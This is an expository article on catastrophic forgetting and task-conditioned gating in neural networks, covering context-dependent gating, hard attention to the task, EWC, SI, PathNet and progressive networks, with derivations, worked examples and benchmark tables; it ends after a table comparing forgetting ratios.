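# Task-conditioned gating against catastrophic forgetting: binary and real-valued masks over units and weights

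## Why networks forget and what a task gate does

Catastrophic forgetting is the tendency of an artificial neural network to lose what it has learned, quickly and almost completely, when it learns something else. A network consists of units (single neurons, or whole filters in an image network) connected by adjustable numbers called weights. The weights store what the network has learned, and training on a second task changes them again. Task-conditioned gating can limit the forgetting by giving each task its own mask, a pattern of open and closed gates over the network, so that later training leaves most of what earlier tasks rely on unchanged. A gate is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that multiplies a unit's output or a single weight.

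In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on 17 sums involving a one, and then on 17 sums involving a two. After a single pass over the twos, the network could no longer do the ones properly. Training moves each weight in whatever direction lowers the error on the current data, and once the old data is gone, that error no longer reflects the old task. The many small weight changes needed for a new task do not mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones, contrary to what Hinton and colleagues speculated in 1986, as recounted in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024). *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) points out that when examples of both tasks are mixed together in training, the weights can settle on values that suit both, so lack of room is not the cause of forgetting.

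How much a network forgets depends on how the tasks clash. Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, worked this out for a linear network. Write a for the similarity of the two tasks' input features and b for the similarity of the answers those features call for, each running from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). After training on the second task, the network's average performance on the first is

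1 − a²(a² − 2ab + 1),

where 1 means perfect memory and 0 means no better than before any training. Unfamiliar inputs (a = 0) give 1, whatever the answers. Familiar inputs with unrelated answers (a = 1, b = 0) give −1, which is worse than never having trained at all.

Researchers call the tension between keeping old knowledge (stability) and taking in new knowledge (plasticity) the stability–plasticity dilemma. A network with all its weights frozen is perfectly stable but learns nothing, while ordinary training is close to the opposite extreme. *The stability-plasticity dilemma* attributes forgetting to the way a standard network spreads each thing it learns over many units. Different memories then share the same weights, and reducing this overlap reduces forgetting.

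### The other defences

*Tunable MAGMAX* (2026), a paper on merging trained models, sorts the remedies into three families, as much of the literature does. Replay mixes old examples, stored or generated, into the training data for the new task. This addresses the cause directly, but *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Zuffer, Burke and Harandi, 2025) notes that storage grows with every task and that keeping old data raises privacy concerns in fields like healthcare.

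Weight stabilisation stores no examples. It adds a penalty for moving the weights that mattered before. Sodhani, Faramarzi and colleagues (2022), in *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning*, write the best-known version, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), as

total loss = loss on the new task + α · Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ′ᵢ)²

Here θᵢ is a weight, θ′ᵢ is its value at the end of the old task, and α sets the overall strength of the penalty. The importance Fᵢ comes from the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix and is large when a small change in the weight would noticeably change the network's predictions. Synaptic intelligence (SI) uses the same kind of penalty but adds up each weight's importance during training instead of computing it afterwards. In both methods, a weight can still change if the change reduces the new task's loss by more than it increases the penalty.

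Gating is a form of parameter isolation, which assigns parts of the network to particular tasks. Some methods of this kind add new parts for every task, while gating selects parts of an existing network. A drawback of parameter isolation, as *Neural Networks Remember More* (2025) notes, is that it often needs a task label at test time to pick the right part.

### Why a closed gate stops the gradient

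Gradient descent, the standard training rule, changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, the rate at which the error changes with that weight. By the chain rule, this gradient is the product of the error signal at the receiving unit and the activity of the sending unit, so it is zero if either is zero.

Take a network with one input x, a layer of hidden units and one output y. Hidden unit j has an incoming weight wⱼ and an outgoing weight vⱼ. It computes hⱼ = max(0, wⱼx), and a gate gⱼ then multiplies the result, so that y = Σⱼ vⱼgⱼhⱼ. With target t, error e = y − t and loss ½e², the gradients for a unit with positive input are:

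- outgoing weight: e · gⱼ · hⱼ
- incoming weight: e · vⱼ · gⱼ · x

Both contain the factor gⱼ, so both are zero when the gate is closed, however large the error is. In a deeper network, e becomes the error passed back from the layer above, and the factor gⱼ remains.

Suppose a network has two hidden units and receives the input x = 1 in both tasks, but task A requires the output 1 and task B requires −1. Training on A without gates has left the incoming weights at w₁ = w₂ = 1 and the outgoing weights at v₁ = v₂ = 0.5, so the output is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. On the first step of task B, the error is 1 − (−1) = 2. Each outgoing weight has gradient 2 × 1 = 2, and each incoming weight has gradient 2 × 0.5 = 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the outgoing weights drop to 0.3 and the incoming weights to 0.9, so the output falls by nearly half, to 2 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.54. Training on B continues until the output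 reaches −1, and since the input is the same in both tasks, the network then outputs −1 for A too.

With gates, only unit 1 is active on task A and only unit 2 on task B. Suppose training on task A has left w₁ = v₁ = 1, while the unused unit 2 has w₂ = 1 and v₂ = 0.5. On task B the output is 0.5 and the target is −1, so the error is 1.5. The gradients are 1.5 for unit 2's outgoing weight v₂ and 0.75 for its incoming weight w₂, but zero for both of unit 1's weights because its gate is closed. Training can therefore move unit 2's output to −1 without changing unit 1, and the network still outputs 1 when the mask for task A is restored.

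Gates do more than supply the task label, which any network needs to give different answers to the same input in different tasks. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* (Flesch, Nagy and colleagues, 2022) tested this with a network that saw images of a blurred spot and judged its horizontal position in one task and its vertical position in the other. The network always received the task label as an extra input. It reached 100% on both tasks when trained on them mixed together, but when trained on one and then the other, it lost the first and applied the second rule to everything. The researchers then fixed the connections from the label by hand, so that each hidden unit got a positive push in one task and a negative push in the other. Because these units output zero when their input is negative, the push worked as a gate. With the units divided between the tasks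 in this way, the network stopped forgetting.

Gating does not always protect weights from change. A partly open gate only scales the gradient, so at g = 0.1 a unit's weights still receive a tenth of it. *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units* (2024) derives the same proportionality for gates over whole modules, and notes that when the gates learn by gradient descent, the wrong module still receives a finite update at a task switch. An ungated output bias shared by all tasks has no protection. A zero gradient guarantees that a weight stays fixed only under plain gradient descent. Optimisers with momentum can keep changing a weight after its gradient has vanished, and weight decay will shrink it regardless.

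### Selecting a subnetwork and protecting it

A mask selects the subnetwork that produces the answer when the network runs, and it can also determine which weights may change during training. In the two-unit network, one set of gates did both, but only because the tasks shared no units.

If tasks share no units, the network runs out of units for new tasks. Flesch, Saxe and Summerfield (2023), who also state the argument that silenced units should escape gradient updates, warn in *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* that strict partitioning reduces the benefits of transfer between tasks along with the interference. Tasks therefore usually share some units, and selecting units for each task is then not enough to prevent forgetting.

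If task B opens both units in the two-unit example while task A still uses only unit 1, the output on B starts at 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, an error of 2.5. Unit 1's gate is open, so both its weights have gradient 2.5 and fall from 1 to 0.75 in one step. The output on A is now 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.56, and it falls below 0.1 by the time the network has learned B. A's mask still selects unit 1, but that unit's weights have changed. If unit 1's weights are frozen during task B, unit 2 learns to contribute −2. The output on B is then 1 − 2 = −1, the output on A stays at 1, and the network reuses unit 1 for B without retraining it.

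Experiments support this. *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024) reports that random gating, which chooses each task's open units at random and so lets tasks share units, performs poorly alone but beats the other approaches when SI also protects the weights. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) reports a similar weakness on ten tasks made from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, where random gates alone averaged 69.9% and EWC averaged 76.3%. On an easier set of handwritten digits, both averaged about 99%.

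Hard attention to the task, introduced in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Hard Attention to the Task* (Serrà, Surís and colleagues, 2018), uses one mask to select units and another to protect what earlier tasks learned. The current task's gates multiply the units' outputs, while a record of all earlier tasks' gates scales down the gradients. The protection has to cover the parts of the network that earlier tasks used. In Hiratani's linear model, blocking updates to randomly chosen weights affected neither retention nor transfer when the network had spare parameters, presumably because the remaining weights absorbed the whole correction.

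### Task labels, output heads and scores

A task gate can work only if something identifies the current task. In their 2022 comparison, van de Ven and colleagues distinguish three settings, which can be illustrated with Split MNIST, a benchmark that divides the ten handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each. In task-incremental learning, the network is told the task at test time and only has to choose between that task's two digits, such as zero and one. In domain-incremental learning, the network isn't told the task, but every task has the same possible answers, such as even and odd. In class-incremental learning, the network must choose among all ten digits without being told the task, so it must in effect work out the task as well.

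The setting also determines the output layer. When tasks are known, each usually gets its own output head, a separate set of output units. Serrà and colleagues treat this as a gate, a hand-set binary mask on the last layer. Separate heads also remove the problem of the shared output bias. In the other two settings, all tasks use a single head.

The table gives mean final accuracy in percent. The CIFAR-100 networks had pretrained, frozen convolutional layers.

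| Method | MNIST, task | MNIST, domain | MNIST, class | CIFAR-100, task | CIFAR-100, domain | CIFAR-100, class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.3 | 60.1 | 19.9 | 61.4 | 18.4 | 7.7 |
| EWC | 99.1 | 63.0 | 20.6 | 76.3 | 21.7 | 8.2 |
| SI | 99.2 | 66.9 | 21.2 | 74.8 | 22.6 | 8.1 |
| Replay (100 stored examples per class) | 99.0 | 93.8 | 88.8 | 76.4 | 39.0 | 37.6 |
| A small separate network per task | 99.6 | – | – | 76.8 | – | – |
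| All tasks trained together | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.2 | 78.8 | 46.9 | 49.8 |

The 19.9% in the class-incremental column is almost exactly what a network would score if it classified the last two digits correctly and the other eight incorrectly. EWC and SI barely improve on that score. Nearly every method does well when given task labels, but this is weak evidence for a method, because anyone with the labels can train a separate small network for each task and forget nothing. On CIFAR-100, separate networks beat EWC, SI and this form of replay. A gating method that prevents forgetting is therefore of little value unless it is more accurate than separate networks or uses fewer resources.

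Mean final accuracy is the average test accuracy over all tasks after training on the last one. A network that scores 0% on the first of two tasks and 100% on the second has the same mean as one that scores 100% and 0%, but the forgetting measure can distinguish them. Sodhani and colleagues compute it by subtracting the final accuracy on each earlier task from the network's best accuracy on that task, then averaging the differences. If the first network once scored 100% on the first task, its forgetting is 100 points. The second network's forgetting is zero, but it didn't learn the second task. Because a method that resists learning can easily achieve low forgetting, the measure should be interpreted alongside mean final accuracy.

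A third measure, the forgetting ratio, puts tasks of unequal difficulty on one scale, where 0 means the network does as well as one trained on all tasks jointly and −1 means it does as badly as a random classifier. Forward transfer measures how much earlier tasks help with later ones.

### Four design questions

Gating methods differ in their answers to four questions.

1. What does a gate multiply, a whole unit or a single weight? Between two layers of 2,000 units there are 4 million weights, so a weight-level mask is far finer and far larger.
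2. Which values may a gate take? A binary gate is open or shut when the network is in use. A real-valued gate can also turn a feature up or down.
3. Who or what chooses the mask? It may be the experimenter, a random draw, or a learning procedure. Van de Ven and colleagues list gradient descent, Hebbian learning (which strengthens connections between units active together) and evolutionary search.
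4. What happens to weights that an earlier task already uses? A method can freeze them, slow their changes, hold them with a penalty such as EWC's, or leave them free.

The answers depend on one another. If the masks never overlap, closed gates already protect the weights of earlier tasks, as freezing would. If they do overlap, a network trained with a method that does not address the fourth question will forget through the shared units, however well the method chooses the masks.

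## Fixed partitions and random gates

The simplest way to choose masks is to fix them before training, either by dividing the network into separate parts and assigning tasks to them or by choosing each task's open units at random. Masse, Grant and Freedman (2018), in *Alleviating catastrophic forgetting using context-dependent gating and synaptic stabilization*, tried both and added one component at a time, so readers can estimate how much each contributes. They took the idea from neuroscience. When an animal switches tasks, mostly separate sets of dendritic branches (the fibres through which a neuron receives its input) can become active, so each task changes connections on its own branches. Masse and colleagues simplified this by turning whole units on or off.

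### From stabilisation to random gates

Their main benchmark was permuted MNIST. Each task applies its own fixed random shuffle to the 784 pixels of every handwritten digit, and the network has to classify the digit. All tasks use the same ten output units, one for each digit. The network had two hidden layers of 2,000 units each and learned 100 tasks in a row, with 20 passes over the data for each task.

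This network reached 98.5% accuracy on any single shuffle. Without a defence against forgetting, its mean accuracy over the tasks seen so far fell to 52.5% after 10 tasks and 19.1% after 100. Guessing would give about 10%.

Weight stabilisation alone preserved accuracy well over 10 tasks but much less well over 100. EWC fell from 95.3% after 10 tasks to 70.8% after 100. SI, which Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017) introduced in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, fell from 97.0% to 82.3%. Earlier tests of these methods had mostly stopped at ten tasks or fewer, too early to see the decline.

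Neither network had any information about which shuffle was in use, so Masse and colleagues added a task signal of 100 extra inputs, one per task. These inputs fed both hidden layers through trainable weights, and all were zero except the current task's. Accuracy after 100 tasks rose to 87.3% with EWC and 89.6% with SI.

They then split the network into five parts with no connections between them. Each task activated one part and silenced the other four, and the network still received the task signal. Removing the connections between parts saved enough weights to give each part 733 units per hidden layer instead of 400, while keeping the total at about 5.6 million weights, the same as in the undivided network. Accuracy was 91.4% with EWC and 93.1% with SI. Each part still had to learn 20 of the 100 tasks, so there was still plenty of interference for the stabilisation to reduce.

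The last version was context-dependent gating, or XdG. For each task, it closes a different random 80% of the units in each hidden layer, leaving 400 open, and uses the same mask in training and testing. Combined with either EWC or SI, XdG reached 95.4% accuracy.

SI with XdG therefore beat plain SI by 13.1 points. The task signal accounts for 7.3 points, the split for 3.5, and the move from fixed parts to random masks for 2.3. More than half of the gain came from telling the network which task it was on, so comparing XdG directly with plain SI overstates the benefit of gating. The last step also does not fully isolate the effect of random masks, because the XdG network dropped the trainable task signal and left fewer units ungated per task than the split network.

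Without any stabilisation, XdG scored 97.1% after 10 tasks, marginally better than SI. After 100 it had fallen to 61.4%, below even EWC.

### Counting the overlap

Unit counts explain most of this collapse. If 100 tasks shared no units, each could have only 20 units per layer. XdG gives each task 400, so any two tasks share about 80 units per layer.

A weight between the two hidden layers is in use only when the units at both of its ends are open. For a random mask with 20% of units open, the chance of that is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. A later task therefore retrains about 4% of the hidden-to-hidden weights that an earlier task relies on. The pixels have no gates, so an input weight is in use whenever its one hidden unit is open, and a later task retrains 20% of those. The same 20% applies to the output weights. After n later tasks, the shares that no later task has touched are

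hidden-to-hidden: 0.96ⁿ  input: 0.8ⁿ

| Later tasks | Hidden-to-hidden weights untouched | Input weights untouched |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 80% |
| 9 | 69% | 13% |
| 99 | 2% | practically none |

These figures are for the first task, which fares worst. Mean accuracy is averaged over all tasks, including the one just learned. Averaged the same way, the untouched shares are 84% and 45% after 10 tasks, and 25% and 5% after 100.

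Weights outside the mask do not change in this design. Masse and colleagues trained with Adam, which uses momentum, but they reset its state at every task boundary, so no momentum carried over.

Retraining a weight doesn't necessarily ruin it for earlier tasks, though. After nine later tasks, only 13% of the first task's input weights are intact, but mean accuracy is still 97.1%. Hiratani's linear model suggests why. In the model, random gating that leaves a fraction α of the input units open multiplies the feature similarity a by α. When the second task has familiar inputs but unrelated answers, memory of the first falls to −1 without gates but only to 0.96 when α is 0.2, so a single overlapping task does little harm. The model covers just two tasks, so it doesn't predict how the harm accumulates over 99 more, but the 2018 result shows that it does accumulate.

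The same counting helps to explain why random masks beat the five-way split. Over 100 tasks, every weight in the undivided network is used for all 100, and every weight in the split network is used for 20. Under XdG, an input or output weight is also used for about 20 tasks, but a hidden-to-hidden weight is used for only about four, and hidden-to-hidden weights make up 4 million of the 5.6 million weights. The drawback is that each task gets a smaller network, with roughly 480,000 active weights against 1.1 million in one part of the split network, though this was evidently enough for permuted MNIST.

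### Why gating and stabilisation help each other

Stabilisation has the opposite weakness to gating. In the versions of EWC and SI used here, a weight's importance is the sum of its importance for every earlier task, so the penalty for changing it can only grow, and after enough tasks the network's weights become hard to change.

Masse and colleagues checked this on a network trained with SI on all 100 tasks. They shifted 1,000 of the weights leading to the output layer, one at a time, by +10 and then by −10. The more important a weight was by SI's measure, the more accuracy fell (correlation −0.904), so the penalty holds the right weights in place. They also measured how far the weights moved during each new task. Late in the sequence, the weights moved less and the network learned the new task less well. SI's decline is therefore partly a failure to learn new tasks and not only forgetting.

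Gates slow the build-up of importance scores on weights. SI scores a weight on one task by multiplying each of its changes by the negative gradient at that step, adding up the products, and dividing the sum by the square of the weight's total change plus a small constant. A weight outside the task's mask has zero gradient, so it gains no importance from that task. The same is true in EWC, whose score is also built from gradients.

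The researchers compared one network trained with SI alone to one trained with both SI and XdG. The distance in the table is how far the weights, taken together, moved while the network learned the 100th task. The last two columns multiply each weight's movement by its importance to show how much the network disturbed weights that earlier tasks need.

| Weights | Mean importance, SI | Mean importance, SI + XdG | Distance, SI | Distance, SI + XdG | Weighted distance, SI | Weighted distance, SI + XdG |
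|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to first hidden layer | 0.793 | 0.216 | 1.21 | 1.65 | 457.33 | 83.56 |
| First to second hidden layer | 0.076 | 0.026 | 1.26 | 8.54 | 109.75 | 17.83 |
| Second hidden layer to output | 1.81 | 0.897 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 12.15 | 3.16 |

With gates, the weights moved further in every layer, but the important ones moved less. The increase was largest between the hidden layers, where the masks overlap least and the weights moved almost seven times as far as they did without gates.

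Masse and colleagues describe the weights that earlier tasks have used little or not at all as a reservoir for new learning. By the 100th task, 98% of the hidden-to-hidden weights in the new mask have already served some earlier task. Most have served only a few, however, so their importance is low and they can still change under the penalty. If an earlier task depends heavily on a weight in the new mask, the penalty holds that weight in place, a protection that XdG alone lacks.

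Weight importance fell by less than the overlap would suggest. Under XdG, a hidden-to-hidden weight is used in 4% of the tasks but keeps about a third of its former importance, presumably because a smaller subnetwork depends more on each of its weights.

### How many gates to close

Closing more gates reduces the overlap between tasks but leaves each task a smaller network. Masse and colleagues tried closing 50%, 67%, 75%, 80% and 86.7% of the units, always with SI. Accuracy after 100 tasks was highest at the top of that range, at 95.4% with 80% closed and 95.5% with 86.7% closed. With 86.7% closed, each task has only about 267 units per layer, but any one later task retrains less than 2% of its hidden-to-hidden weights. About 17% of the first task's hidden-to-hidden weights stay unchanged through all 99 later tasks. The best setting depends on the size of the network and the number of tasks.

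In a run of 500 tasks, XdG closed about 92% of the units for each task. Average accuracy at the end was 90.7% for SI with XdG and 54.9% for SI alone. Accuracy with XdG declined gradually, and the network never suddenly ran out of capacity.

They also ran hard attention to the task, which learns its masks and has no penalty, on the same 100 shuffles. It averaged 93.0%, while SI with XdG, which combines a penalty with random masks, averaged 95.8% when given the same 100 passes over each task's data. The margin deserves some caution because the researchers tuned one of hard attention's settings and left nearly all the others at their defaults. They suggest that adding stabilisation to hard attention might improve it too.

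### Photographs and recurrent networks

Permuted MNIST is an easy test in one respect, because the inputs change completely from task to task while the answers stay the same, and this combination causes little forgetting in Hiratani's model.

Masse and colleagues' second benchmark comes closer to the harmful case, in which familiar inputs require new answers. They shrank ImageNet's photographs to 32 × 32 pixels and divided its 1,000 classes into 100 tasks of ten. They pretrained the convolutional layers on other small photographs and then froze them, so gating and further learning took place only in two fully connected layers of 2,000 units. All tasks shared ten output units, so the unit that stood for a kit fox in the first task stood for a cougar in the second. The ceiling is 56.5%, the average accuracy of networks that started afresh on every task and did not have to retain earlier ones.

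The table gives mean accuracy in percent after 100 tasks on both benchmarks. A dash marks a combination that the researchers did not report.

| Network | MNIST, no penalty | MNIST, EWC | MNIST, SI | ImageNet, no penalty | ImageNet, EWC | ImageNet, SI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gates, no task signal | 19.1 | 70.8 | 82.3 | 10.5 | 11.6 | 12.3 |
| Task signal | – | 87.3 | 89.6 | – | 44.4 | 42.7 |
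| Five parts and task signal | – | 91.4 | 93.1 | – | 42.5 | 40.0 |
| XdG | 61.4 | 95.4 | 95.4 | 28.1 | 52.4 | 50.7 |

On ImageNet, stabilisation barely helped without a task signal, as expected, since the same output unit means different things in different tasks and the network has no information about which meaning applies. Adding the task signal brought by far the largest gain, about 30 points or more. Splitting the network into five made results slightly worse, although a fixed partition had helped on permuted MNIST. Random gates added about eight points to the gain from the task signal, and with EWC they came within about four points of the ceiling.

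Giving each task its own output units is a simpler way to reach similar accuracy. When Masse and colleagues used ten output units per task and no gates in the hidden layers, EWC reached 54.9% and SI 51.1%, each slightly better than the same penalty with XdG and shared outputs. They object that separate outputs require a unit for every class that might appear, and the full list may not be known in advance. But XdG needs a task label too, and a designer could add ten outputs whenever a new label appears, if the network is allowed to grow. They reported no run that combined XdG with separate outputs, so these results don't show whether hidden gates would still have helped.

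The third test used a recurrent network of 256 LSTM cells, units with a built-in memory that carries information from one moment to the next. The network learned 20 tasks modelled on neuroscience experiments in which a subject watches moving dots and responds with an eye movement. Some of the tasks contradict each other because one requires looking in the direction of motion and another requires looking the opposite way. SI with a task signal averaged 80.0%, with 43.1% on its worst task. SI with XdG averaged 98.2%, with 92.9% on its worst task.

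Gating also worked when the network learned from rewards instead of correct answers. The network averaged 96.4% accuracy across tasks, with 86.4% on its worst task. The researchers had to redefine SI's importance score using changes in reward, because the usual training loss relies on reward estimates that can be very inaccurate early in training.

### What fixing the masks in advance costs

XdG adds little overhead, since a mask for the MNIST network consists of 4,000 binary choices made without training. But like other task gates, XdG depends on a task label, and a wrong label selects a mask that shares only about a fifth of its active units with the right one. Van de Ven and colleagues note that inferring a missing label has proved difficult.

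The gating rate also has to be set, usually by comparing complete runs over the task sequence, but a system that meets its tasks one at a time can't rerun the sequence to compare rates. Masse and colleagues chose the gating rate this way, and they chose the strength of the penalty by its mean accuracy over the whole sequence. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) later tested XdG and also set the rate by grid search. Even with tuning, random gates don't always work. In *Continual Learning of Dynamical Systems in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Hashemi, Durstewitz and Koppe (2026) tuned XdG without stabilisation for a recurrent network trained on four chaotic systems in turn, and it still failed.

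The random draw also ignores what the tasks have in common. Two nearly identical tasks share about 80 units per layer, and so do two that conflict. Masse and colleagues acknowledge that XdG in this form probably doesn't support transfer. Hiratani's model puts a number on the loss. Measure transfer as the performance on a second task before any training on it, where 0 means no help from the first task and 1 means perfect performance. With b for the similarity of the answers, transfer under random gating is

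αa(2b − αa).

For two identical tasks (a = b = 1), this gives 1 without gates and 0.36 with a fifth of the units open. If every degree of similarity is equally likely, average transfer is highest with three quarters of the units open. Retention is well short of perfect at that setting and keeps improving as more gates close, so no single rate maximizes both.

Hiratani's remedy is to test the previous task's mask on the new task before training. The smaller the error, the more likely the network is to keep that mask rather than draw a new one at random. In simulations, this raised average transfer with a fairly small loss of retention. *Artificial Neuronal Ensembles with Learned Context Dependent Gating* (Tilley et al., 2023) replaces the random draw with a network that learns which units to open.

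## Learning which units to open: hard attention to the task

Random masks give every task the same number of units, chosen without regard to what they compute. Hard attention to the task (HAT), which Serrà and colleagues published in the same year as XdG, learns how many units each task uses and which ones. The network learns each task's mask by gradient descent along with its weights. The masks of earlier tasks then determine which weights can still change.

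Serrà and colleagues begin by observing that two tasks can differ even when their data are the same. For example, a network might learn to tell birds from dogs, then learn to tell brown animals from black ones using the same photographs. Only the task label distinguishes the two tasks, so HAT conditions every layer on that label.

### From a task label to a mask

For each task and each hidden layer, HAT keeps a task embedding, a list of trainable numbers with one entry e per unit. The unit's gate is

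a = σ(s · e), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the positive scale s sets how abruptly it switches between them. With s = 1, an embedding of 0.05 gives a gate of 0.51, which leaves the unit about half open. With s = 400, the same embedding gives σ(20), which differs from 1 by about two parts in a billion, and an embedding of −0.05 gives a gate just as close to 0. When s is large, only the sign of the embedding matters, unless the embedding is very near zero.

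These masks are small. The network in the main experiment has 7.1 million parameters, and each new task adds 4,544 embedding values, one for each of the 448 convolutional filters and 4,096 fully connected units.

### Which weights freeze

HAT keeps a record A for every unit, which starts at zero. After each task it updates the record with that task's gate:

A ← max(A, a)

A unit that any earlier task has opened therefore keeps a value near 1 for good. During later tasks, HAT multiplies the gradient g of every weight by a factor that depends on the records of the two units it connects:

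g′ = [1 − min(A_out, A_in)] · g

Here A_in belongs to the sending unit and A_out to the receiving unit. The weight freezes only when their minimum is near 1, which requires that earlier tasks have used both units.

In a small example, a weight matrix connects units L1 and L2 in the lower layer to units U1 and U2 in the upper layer. Task 1 has used only L1 and U1.

| Weight | A_in | A_out | Factor on the gradient | During task 2 |
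|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 → U1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | frozen |
| L2 → U1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | free |
| L1 → U2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | free |
| L2 → U2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | free |

In the second row, task 2 can change a weight that leads into a unit task 1 uses, but this doesn't affect task 1 as long as its mask is applied. Suppose that on some image from task 1, L1 computes 1 and L2 computes 3, and that their weights into U1 are 0.8 and 0.2. Task 1's mask closes L2, so U1 receives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. If training on task 2 then moves the second weight from 0.2 to −5, U1 still receives 0.8 × 1 − 5 × 0 = 0.8 under task 1's mask. Without the mask it would receive −14.2, so the network must apply the old mask at test time to protect the old task. The third weight, from L1 to U2, can also change because task 1's mask closes U2 and discards whatever it computes.

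The argument holds only if the closed gate is exactly zero. If L2's gate had ended at 0.001, the change would shift U1's input by about 0.016. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), a paper on classifying radar signals, describes a version that prevents this by rounding the gates to 0 or 1 at each task boundary.

A weight freezes only when earlier tasks have used the units at both of its ends, so capacity runs down more slowly than the count of used units suggests. When earlier tasks have used half the units in each of two neighbouring layers, only a quarter of the weights between those layers are frozen. The first layer loses capacity faster because pixels have no gates and are effectively always in use, so every weight from the image into a used unit freezes.

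### Training gates that end up almost binary

A truly binary gate is a step function of its embedding. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the step, so gradient descent has nothing to follow. HAT uses the sigmoid as a stand-in and makes it steeper over the course of each epoch (one pass through the training data):

s = 1/s_max + (s_max − 1/s_max) · (b − 1)/(B − 1)

Here b is the index of the current batch, B is the number of batches in the epoch, and s_max is the final scale, normally 400. On the first batch s is 0.0025 and every gate is near one half, so all units take part equally. By the last batch the gates are almost binary. The gates return to near one half at the start of the next epoch, and at test time s stays at s_max.

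This schedule, which Serrà and colleagues call annealing, brought a problem of its own: the embeddings hardly moved. The slope of the gate with respect to its embedding is s · σ(se) · [1 − σ(se)]. For an embedding of 0.05, that is about 0.0006 on the first batch because s is tiny. It peaks at about 4.5 roughly 8% of the way through the epoch, then falls below a millionth by the end because the sigmoid has gone flat. The remedy is to divide this slope out of the embedding's gradient q and put in the slope of an ordinary sigmoid, scaled up by s_max:

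q′ = q · s_max · σ(e)[1 − σ(e)] / (s · σ(se)[1 − σ(se)])

which simplifies to

q′ = q · s_max · [cosh(se) + 1] / (s · [cosh(e) + 1])

For the embedding of 0.05, the effective slope is now about 100 throughout the epoch. For numerical stability, HAT limits e to between −6 and 6 and se to between −50 and 50. Beyond the second limit, the correction no longer fully offsets the flattening of the sigmoid. An embedding of 1 reaches this limit an eighth of the way through the epoch and then practically stops learning until the next epoch.

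Serrà and colleagues had first tried a learning rate 10 to 50 times higher for the embeddings, which worked almost as well but added a setting that would be hard to choose in general. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam did worse than this higher learning rate. The researchers also tried schedules in which s rises to infinity, so that the gates become exactly binary and nothing is forgotten, but overall performance was lower.

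### A price on unused units

Nothing so far stops the first task from opening every unit. HAT therefore adds a penalty to the loss:

total loss = loss on the task + c · R

R = Σ a(1 − A) / Σ (1 − A)

Both sums run over all hidden units, and c sets the strength of the penalty. With binary gates, R is the fraction of the unused units that the new task opens. When two of four units are unused, R is 1/2 if the new task opens one of them and one used unit, and zero if it opens only the two used units.

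Reusing a unit therefore adds nothing to the penalty R, although training on the new task cannot change the frozen weights. The penalty for opening an unused unit grows as fewer remain: opening one of 1,000 adds 0.001 to R, while opening one of the last ten adds 0.1. A plain penalty on all open units, including those used by earlier tasks, gave slightly lower accuracy.

### PathNet and progressive networks

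Two earlier methods also gave tasks their own parts of a network, and both serve as baselines for HAT. In *Progressive Neural Networks*, Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016) add a complete new network, a column, for every task and freeze all the earlier columns. A layer in the new column takes input from its own previous layer and from the matching layers of the old columns:

h_new = f(W · h_own + Σⱼ Uⱼ · hⱼ)

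Here f(x) = max(0, x), the hⱼ are the activities in old column j, and W and the Uⱼ are trainable weights. Information flows only from old columns to new ones, so performance on the old tasks cannot get worse. In practice, small trainable modules called adapters replace the matrices Uⱼ to limit the number of parameters.

The design did help with transfer on video games. Rusu and colleagues scored each network by its average score during training, as a percentage of what a fresh network achieved on the same game. On variants of Pong, two columns averaged 209%, against 181% for retraining a single network that had learned another variant. On Atari games the two approaches scored about the same, at 132% and 133%. On 3D mazes the averages were 491% and 235%, but the medians were only 115% and 112%, so a few pairs of games account for most of that gap. The drawback is that the network grows by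 a column with every task, and the later columns used less and less of their capacity.

*PathNet* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2017) keeps the size of the network fixed. Each layer contains 10 or 20 small modules, and a task can use only a few per layer. An evolutionary search chooses which modules form the task's path. In each round, it picks two candidate paths at random, trains each briefly by gradient descent, and overwrites the worse path with a slightly altered copy of the better one. When the task ends, PathNet freezes the best path and resets every other weight to a random starting value. On pairs of tasks that each required telling two noisy digits apart, PathNet learned the second task in 167 rounds on average, compared with 195 for learning from scratch and 229 for retraining the first task's path. Fernando and colleagues tested transfer from one task to the next, but not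 across long sequences.

Like PathNet, HAT builds a path for each task, but its paths consist of individual units, have no preset width, and need no separate search.

### Eight datasets in ten random orders

Serrà and colleagues' main experiment used eight image datasets, each as a separate task: two sets of small photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), faces, clothing, printed letters, handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs. They ran every method on the same ten random task orders. All methods used a similar network with three convolutional and two fully connected hidden layers, matched at 7.1 million parameters, and each task had its own output head.

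They introduced the forgetting ratio for this comparison. For one task it is

ρ = (A_seq − A_rand) / (A_joint − A_rand) − 1

where A_seq is the accuracy after learning the tasks in sequence, A_joint is the accuracy of a network that learned all of them together, and A_rand is that of a random classifier. If random guessing scores 10%, joint training 90% and the sequential network 82%, then ρ = 72/80 − 1 = −0.1. The table gives ρ averaged over the tasks learned so far. The last column is the standard deviation over the ten runs.

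| Method | After 1 task | After 2 tasks | After 8 tasks | Deviation after 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAT | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.06 | 0.01 |
| Progressive networks | −0.10 | −0.11 | −0.11 | 0.01 |
| PathNet | −0.02 | −0.09 | −0.17 | 0.23 |
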